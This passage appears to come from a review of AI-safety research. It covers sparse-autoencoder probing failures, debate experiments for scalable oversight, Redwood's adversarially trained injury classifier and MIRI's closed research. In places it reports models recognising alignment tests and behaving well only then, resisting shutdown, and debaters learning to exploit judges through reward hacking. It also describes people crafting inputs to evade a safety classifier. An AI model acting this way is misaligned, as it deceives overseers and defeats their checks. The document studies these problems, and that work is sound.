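- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that these SAEs had not learned cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAEs altogether.
- Latents may represent accidental differences in the data as clearly as they represent the real ones, so that using only a few latents gives no protection.

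Better training might solve the second and third problems, while the first could be a fundamental weakness of the method. The team guessed that several of these problems were present at once, but its experiment could not separate them.

Members of the team also disagreed about how much the experiment should count. Neel Nanda, one of its senior researchers, wrote that he had not changed his mind because of this experiment alone, in an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments on the report. Nanda would have been content if the SAE probes had come a close second, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks doubted that the experiment tested this.

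Together, the failures are better evidence than any one of them, but the studies were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the report and the unlearning study. All four projects used Gemma Scope SAEs, so a defect in those SAEs could have affected all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main results with another group's SAEs on a Llama model.

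Publication bias, on the other hand, strengthens the team's argument. Researchers who got an SAE to beat a good baseline had good reason to publish, because the method was popular and such results were in demand. If few convincing successes had appeared, there were probably few unpublished ones.

### Too informal for a paper

Smith and colleagues did not think their findings were a good fit for a paper, so they posted them on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where alignment researchers discuss their work. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team had also posted replications, early findings and negative results that did not yet meet its standard for a paper, and had asked readers to treat them like ideas a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

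A conference might have accepted a paper on the subject, since ICML accepted one by Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025. But they had used 113 datasets and five baselines, while the DeepMind team had one task and four possible explanations for its result. Under the NeurIPS rules for negative results, reviewers could reasonably have asked for experiments to decide between those explanations.

Posting informally saved that work but made the post somewhat less useful to readers. It contains unfinished notes where links were meant to go, and it doesn't give exact scores for the sparse probes, so other groups will find it harder to compare their own results.

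It also let the team report results that would hardly have justified their own paper. For example, the post describes several variations on fine-tuning an SAE for chat, such as resetting some of its latents first or adding the probe's training prompts to the data. None made a clear difference on the harmful-request task.

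## What happened to sparse-autoencoder research afterwards

The DeepMind report of March 2025 changed the plans of the team that wrote it, but its effect on other groups is harder to establish. They kept publishing on SAEs into 2026. Some made narrower claims for the method, and several began checking the tests researchers had used to judge it.

### Finding concepts nobody had specified

In a June 2025 reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that in each failure, researchers had started with a concept, such as dangerous biology, and used an SAE to detect it, steer a model towards it or remove it. They argued that SAEs should do better when nobody can say in advance which concept matters. ICML published the paper in 2026 under a milder title that dropped the part about known concepts.

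An "unknown" concept in this sense may be an ordinary one. For example, an editor may understand surprise but not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

The argument also explains the failures. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activations it came from, so a probe on the original activations has at least as much information to use. Prompting steers a model well because developers train models to follow instructions. But probes and instructions are of little use until somebody has named the concept to detect or steer toward.

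The main evidence is a study of hypothesis generation by the same five researchers. They took a collection of texts with an outcome attached, such as news headlines and the number of readers who engaged with them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, and treat the description as a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

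They compared the SAE method with prompting a language model for hypotheses, with topic models, with counts of short phrases, and with a version that skipped the SAE and selected directly from the embeddings. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than these baselines, and human raters found them more helpful. This is the clearest success for SAEs against a range of baselines, although Peng and colleagues summarise it without giving figures.

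Their other main example is work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and experiments that intervened on the model supported the idea. These results are good evidence that the latent mattered, but they don't show that an SAE was the best way to find it.

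Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Once researchers have used an SAE to find a concept that may predict clicks, they can label the headlines for that concept and test the prediction without the SAE. A latent that responds to only half the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead researchers to the concept.

Peng and colleagues drew the line between known and unknown concepts after seeing which experiments had worked, so those experiments aren't an independent test of it. They accept that SAEs have also had some success with known concepts. Simpler methods can make discoveries too, as Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression did with the punctuation in AI-written text.

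Peng and colleagues name no result that would refute their position, but a suitable test isn't hard to design. Someone could plant 50 patterns in a collection of texts, each with a known effect on an outcome, and give the texts to two teams with equal budgets. One team would use an SAE, and the other would use a current language model without an SAE. If the second team repeatedly found as many of the patterns, with no more false leads, SAEs would have no special advantage at discovery. The existing comparison with prompting dates from early 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

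### Better labels for steering

*AxBench* found that SAEs were much worse than prompting at steering models. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that this was partly due to poor labels and a poor choice of steering strength, and they defended SAEs on a task where the concept is known.

They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post by subject, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all latents.

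With these changes, SAE steering came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. The original test therefore probably understated what SAEs can do, though SAE steering still did worse than prompting.

The comparison favours SAEs in one way, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good latent, while *AxBench* had fixed its 500 concepts beforehand. Their method also loses one of the main attractions of SAEs because it needs labelled examples. A researcher who has those can train a probe or fine-tune the model directly.

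### Recovering 9% of the true features

Neither reply addressed whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known concepts for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used an average of 20 at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

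When all the features were equally common, the SAEs reproduced 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance in this version, and two popular designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered 297 features (9%) and 225 features (7%) respectively.

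Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If BatchTopK had recovered exactly the 297 most common features, they would have made up about 60% of all feature occurrences in the data. This helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features. The missing features could be the important ones for someone looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour in a model.

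Korznikov and colleagues think a more realistic test would only be harder, because their artificial features occurred independently and real features don't. But their test may have been too hard in another respect, because features are harder to separate when more of them are active per dimension. The test had 20 active features for 100 dimensions, while the SAEs in their main comparison on a real model had about 160 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 7 per 100.

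However, a later version of the paper added two designs, and one of them, TopK, recovered features much better, so the test wasn't impossible. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average. TopK also came first on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. The 9% therefore applies to particular designs under particular conditions, and is not an estimate of the share of a language model's concepts that SAEs find.

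### SAEs with random parts

The second half of *Sanity Checks* used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the model in DeepMind's experiment. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, so it could learn when to activate each latent but not what the latent stood for. The second had an encoder fixed at random directions. The third could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

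If training an SAE teaches it a model's concepts, the ordinary version should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK at one layer:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder almost fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
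| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing columns give accuracy at detecting concepts such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

Another test measured how interpretable the latents were. One language model labelled each latent, and a second used the label to predict which other texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best random baseline 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. Even with a fixed encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

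The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across the layers and models in the later version, the trained SAE was significantly better than a random baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. At a later layer of Gemma, a probe on five latents from the trained SAE was wrong 10% of the time, compared with 17% for the best baseline.

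The almost-fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given true feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this baseline can still learn a lot.

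That explanation does not apply to the fixed decoder and fixed encoder, which still score close to fully trained SAEs on several tests. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have some that match a concept by chance. A latent with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had raised a similar doubt before the DeepMind report, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The SAEs' latents were still about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

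Of the two examples of discovery, this threatens the one about how a model works more than the one about headlines. Researchers check a hypothesis about headlines against the headlines themselves, and it can be true even if no language model represents it. A claim about how a model works needs more evidence than a readable latent, so Lindsey and colleagues' interventions were important.

### From faulty SAEs to faulty tests

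*Sanity Checks* became less critical of SAEs as its authors revised it. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on ICML's page reports the same scores for the random baselines but concludes that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The later version of the paper describes the findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

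Heap and colleagues' paper changed in a similar way. Its title at ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the metrics instead of the SAEs.

The narrower conclusions are easier to defend, because similar scores for a trained SAE and a random baseline could mean either that training achieved little or that the test can't detect what it achieved. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, ICML 2026) found support for the second explanation. Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, by measuring how much scores vary between random seeds, whether they track the truth on artificial data, and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks, and he recommends that nobody use them. The others were noisier and worse at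 telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

Unreliable tests cast doubt on past successes as well as past failures. Many papers had proposed new SAE designs because they scored better on benchmarks, and some of those gains may have been noise. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) still describes SAEs as important tools, but reports only weak consensus about which benchmarks to use.

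### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team explained its new direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It recommended that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model and reading its written reasoning.

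The team criticized its past work more strongly than it had in March. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It now called this a significant tactical error, because nobody could say what a slightly smaller reconstruction error made possible. It had learned far more from tests on practical tasks, including one in which sparse probes did not do better on unfamiliar data, contrary to prediction.

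Google DeepMind still considered SAEs powerful for finding unexpected things inside a model, but thought that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. Peng and colleagues held a similar position. The team was also enthusiastic about SAE research on auditing, in which investigators try to uncover a hidden goal or signs of scheming in a model, but noted that many people were already working on this.

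Some readers thought the new approach would discourage good science. One commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparing interpretability with methods that don't use a model's internals favours work that improves a score over work that produces understanding.

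DeepMind responded to this kind of worry by arguing that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers can give a model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. DeepMind's researchers still disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs.

### Anthropic's mixture of methods

Anthropic's researchers kept using learned features, but as one tool among several. According to DeepMind's statement, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic picks a puzzling behaviour and tries features, probes and steering until it understands that behaviour. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help during the investigation.

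Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted that direction, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

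This fits the distinction between known and unknown concepts, since the team knew what it wanted to suppress. SAE enthusiasts might have hoped SAEs would do well on this test, because they were built partly to find clean directions for concepts.

### Did the report redirect the field?

Yearly counts of SAE papers or researchers would be the best evidence of a shift in effort, but the available evidence is much rougher. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That figure covers much more than SAEs, and it can't show what happened after March 2025. SAE papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 show that work continued, but not whether there was more or less of it.

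One team, at DeepMind, certainly moved away from SAEs, but its own report was not the only cause of that decision. The unlearning study had appeared in October 2024, *AxBench* and Heap and colleagues' paper in January 2025, and Kantamneni and colleagues' study in February, all before the DeepMind report. Peng and colleagues describe DeepMind's decision as a response to *AxBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. A researcher who abandoned SAEs that spring could have been reacting to any of these papers.

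The wider change of strategy had other causes too. By late 2025, models showed behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising tests and resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and found that older interpretability methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. It might well have changed course even if the SAE probes had performed best. But it says it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion about SAEs without testing them on practical tasks.

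The report's clearest outside influence is on what other researchers felt they had to answer. Peng and colleagues open with DeepMind's decision as an example of the pessimism they want to correct, and Korznikov and colleagues cite the report among the failures that prompted their own tests. A team that had stopped working on SAEs without announcing it would have given them nothing to cite. One long-standing critic of this kind of interpretability thanked Nanda for the December statement and remarked that ["Most people pivot quietly."](#)

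### What SAEs can still claim

The failures refuted the claim that probes built on current SAEs are generally more robust than linear probes. They also refuted the assumption that an SAE with better reconstruction gives a better account of the model, since an SAE can reproduce most of the variance in artificial data and still miss over 90% of the features. Researchers can no longer treat sensible feature labels as proof that an SAE has found a model's own concepts.

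The case against SAE steering is less settled. Prompting still works better, but better labels and settings closed much of the gap. No one has shown that all SAEs must miss most true features, since TopK SAEs recovered far more of them than other designs did on the artificial data. That result may not carry over to real models, because TopK SAEs with random components remained competitive with a fully trained one on Gemma's activations.

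The claim that SAEs help people discover things they weren't looking for has held up, partly because fewer experiments have tested it. In one group's study, SAE-based hypothesis generation outperformed several baselines. For model auditing, the important test is to compare investigators who use SAEs with equally skilled investigators who use the best simple tools.

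## Two findings that were later read differently: debate and the injury classifier

Researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from the failures of sparse autoencoders. Two projects from 2022 are easier to assess, because the same researchers or other groups have since revisited them. A team at New York University reported that reading a debate did not help people answer hard questions, but later experiments found that it could. Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation, reported progress in training a classifier to catch descriptions of injury, but four months later said the project had fallen well short of its goal.

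### How debate could help a weaker judge

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is a problem when people can't tell which answer is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

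Suppose one debater claims that a thousand numbers add up to 51,204, and the other says this is wrong. The judge has no time to add them up. The first debater has to give subtotals for the two halves of the list, and the second picks a half whose subtotal is false. They repeat this on the chosen half until, after about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

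Irving and colleagues made this idea precise using complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks answers directly can handle only NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two agents tried to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

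People don't play perfectly, though, and debate helps only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Finding out whether this is true for human judges requires experiments.

### Two studies in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple version of debate, with people in every role, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer.

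Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and added one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus when that answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story, enough time to search it but not to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues divided the questions into three groups, according to why they had chosen each question's incorrect option, and report accuracy separately for each group.

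| What the judge saw | Wrong answer had fooled hurried readers | Careful readers had found it the most tempting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. The study was large enough that a ten-point improvement would have been obvious. The released data cover 1,472 questions, and three people judged each one, so each condition should have about 4,400 judgements. If these were independent, chance would rarely shift the difference between two conditions by more than about two points.

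Parrish and colleagues suggested several reasons debate might still work elsewhere. The writers worked independently, so none of them pointed out weaknesses in the opposing argument. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments. The time limit was also artificial, although pilot runs with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave similar results.

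The group then added replies, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). A new set of freelancers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could also abstain. At first the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These are the results after the judges had seen the replies:

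| Abstaining pays below | What the judge saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When abstentions are excluded, the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies at more than 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

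Parrish and colleagues concluded that for reading comprehension questions, "debate is not a helpful format". This conclusion was broader than their evidence supported, because in both studies the judges could look through the story themselves.

### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions, but its judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the stories. The software marked these quotations as genuine. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

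The researchers compared debate with a setup they called consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is.

Judges were correct in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and debate's true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The researchers also started the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people, though they checked whether this mattered.

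They gave each judge a score that rewarded honest confidence and penalised long sessions:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 *t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1, and one who gave the correct answer a probability of only 1% would lose more than six points. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had stopped immediately at 50%.

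The paper contains another null result. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported a positive result for debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story.

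| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the language-model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would reward persuasion. But Khan and colleagues caution that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

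### Which change made the difference

Michael and colleagues listed three differences between their experiment and the earlier ones. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, judges could ask questions, and judges could not see the story.

Later results make the first two explanations look less important. Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. Skilled people might make better use of extra rounds than the language models that debated in all three studies, but hiding the story is the most likely explanation.

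Kenton and colleagues' main experiment supports this. They used language models as judges on nine tasks. In three of these, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Every judge except the weakest did better on these three tasks with debate than when answering alone, but all of them did best when they could read the article themselves. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges, who gained nothing from arguments about a story when they could consult it.

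On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no more information than the judge, a GPT-3.5 judge did slightly better with debate than alone. Debate made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did worse with it.

The later studies also used a different baseline. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to the story and some well-chosen quotations, whereas Michael and colleagues compared debate between two opposed experts with consultancy, in which a single expert may be lying. Debate has usually done better than consultancy, including on every type of task Kenton and colleagues tested, but they think consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI advice, cites other criticism of consultancy as a benchmark.

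A harder baseline for debate is "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates* includes this comparison:

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of that gain on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones. The debaters' replies to each other added at most a few points.

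The unaided judges in Khan and colleagues' comparison saw no quotations, so the improvement from 60% to 88% combines the effect of the quotations with the effect of the arguments. Parrish and colleagues found that quotations alone were useful. Showing some judges the debaters' quotations without the arguments, while still hiding the story, would separate the two effects.

The null results from 2022 therefore still hold for the conditions that Parrish and colleagues tested. They were too narrow to show that debate doesn't help with reading comprehension. They also provided little evidence about supervising advanced AI, because the judges could check the debaters' claims, and researchers want debate for cases in which the system knows something the judge can't easily check.

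Consultancy has a more worrying weakness when the AI argues for the answer it believes, a setting closer to real use that Kenton and colleagues also studied. A judge who heard only one consultant was about as likely to be convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so training on such judgements could reinforce the AI's mistakes. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected somewhat more correct answers.

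### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept working on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how debate training might support an argument that an AI research agent won't sabotage its developer's work. One of the argument's four main claims is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. The sketch lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument became convincing.

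Recent experiments mostly test when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that it helped when the AI critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Otherwise debate didn't help, and extra rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. These results come from a single pair of consultant models, so they only weakly suggest that very weak judges may find an argument between experts hard to follow.

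The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people without hiding a text from them. It used ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Participants in the debate group picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

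These numbers are less impressive than they look. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing. The percentages are also consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but they report a *p*-value of 1.0 for that result, which provides no evidence for the claim.

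With language models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from the debaters than the human judges did.

These experiments all measure judges, while the original proposal was about training. Carro and colleagues cite two training results from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A newer paper by Kenton and colleagues gave what Carro and colleagues call the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

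None of this would have surprised Parrish and colleagues much, since they had said their first null result might be specific to its set-up. Someone who saw only the titles of the two null-result papers had more reason to give up on debate than the researchers did, and some of the researchers went on to test other set-ups. Samuel Bowman, for example, worked on both null results and on the studies by Michael's and Khan's teams. Michael and colleagues began their pilots in autumn 2022, around the time the second null result appeared.

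### Redwood's search for a classifier that never fails

Redwood was worried that a system might behave well on almost every input and still do something catastrophic on one that its developers never tested. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. People or programs search for inputs on which the model fails, the developers train the model on those inputs, and the search begins again.

Redwood used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model continued passages of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any continuation that seemed to describe an injury. Redwood wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never described an injury, without making the writing worse.

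Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) that the classifier could be very strict without noticeably harming the quality of the text. Even before adversarial training, it reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

The team then attacked the classifier in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but got past the classifier.
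- A program paraphrased passages that had already succeeded.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested which words to replace.

After training on the successful attacks, the team measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure.

| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

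Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, without making the classifier worse on ordinary text. This is a real improvement, but the classifier was still far from never failing. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The contractors were using kinds of attack the team had trained the classifier on, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds.

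Redwood initially said the tool made finding failures about a thousand times cheaper, comparing the 13 minutes, which cost about $8, with random sampling. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also be much faster than random sampling. One of the researchers agreed and said a direct comparison had since shown that the tool made contractors about twice as fast, at least for the mild failures they were finding. The thousandfold figure came from a weak baseline, as did the speed-ups that McGreivy and Hakim re-tested in fluid mechanics.

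### Redwood's second account

In September 2022 the team published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team thought success would have been the first demonstration of a deep-learning system avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The project had fallen well short of this original aim.

The classifier still missed some injuries in randomly sampled text, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate. At one failure in 33,000, a sample of 100,000 continuations would contain only about three, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. But the classifier still missed some descriptions of serious injury that a person would recognise at once, which is harder to excuse.

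The researchers thought that poor choices in their own training process could explain the results, and they did not claim to have shown that adversarial training doesn't work. They would have liked to define the task differently and to train the text generator itself instead of only filtering its output. That would have meant starting almost from scratch, and they expected to learn faster from simpler problems.

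The team also added a note to the original announcement saying its tone had been too positive for such weak results. Commenters on the Alignment Forum welcomed the correction, and one wrote that the team had avoided always framing its research in a positive light.

The paper's measurements were correct, and adversarial training did make failures harder to find. But the favourable account obscured a change of goal, from a classifier that never failed to one that took twice as long to fool. Readers could notice the change because Redwood had publicly described the project before it had results. That announcement worked a little like pre-registration, though Redwood didn't commit to a particular test or specify what would count as failure.

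Someone classifying papers by their abstracts would have recorded a failure for debate and a success for adversarial training. Both entries would be correct for the experiments but misleading about the approaches. A funder relying on these entries might have dropped debate just before it worked under more relevant conditions, and paid for another round of adversarial training without knowing how disappointed Redwood was with the first.

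Correcting the record also took much more work for debate than for the injury classifier. Michael and colleagues needed a new experiment, with seven months of data collection, to show that the null result on debate was narrow. Redwood's researchers needed only some follow-up tests and a blog post, but much of what they reported was their own view of how far the project had fallen short, which an outsider could not have supplied.

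## Failures that stayed private: MIRI's closed research and company publication rules

Readers could compare Redwood's second account with a published paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, announced in 2020 that its largest project had not worked, but it did not publish the research, so outsiders did not learn what its researchers had tried.

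### What MIRI kept to itself

The project began in 2017, alongside MIRI's older mathematical research. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares wrote that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

Soares did describe the project's aims. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. This works for many problems but produces networks that people struggle to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose results would be transparent and easier to align from the start. It also wanted to test deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software. Its staff wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell.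 They did not expect their algorithms to compete with ordinary machine learning at tasks such as recognising cats.

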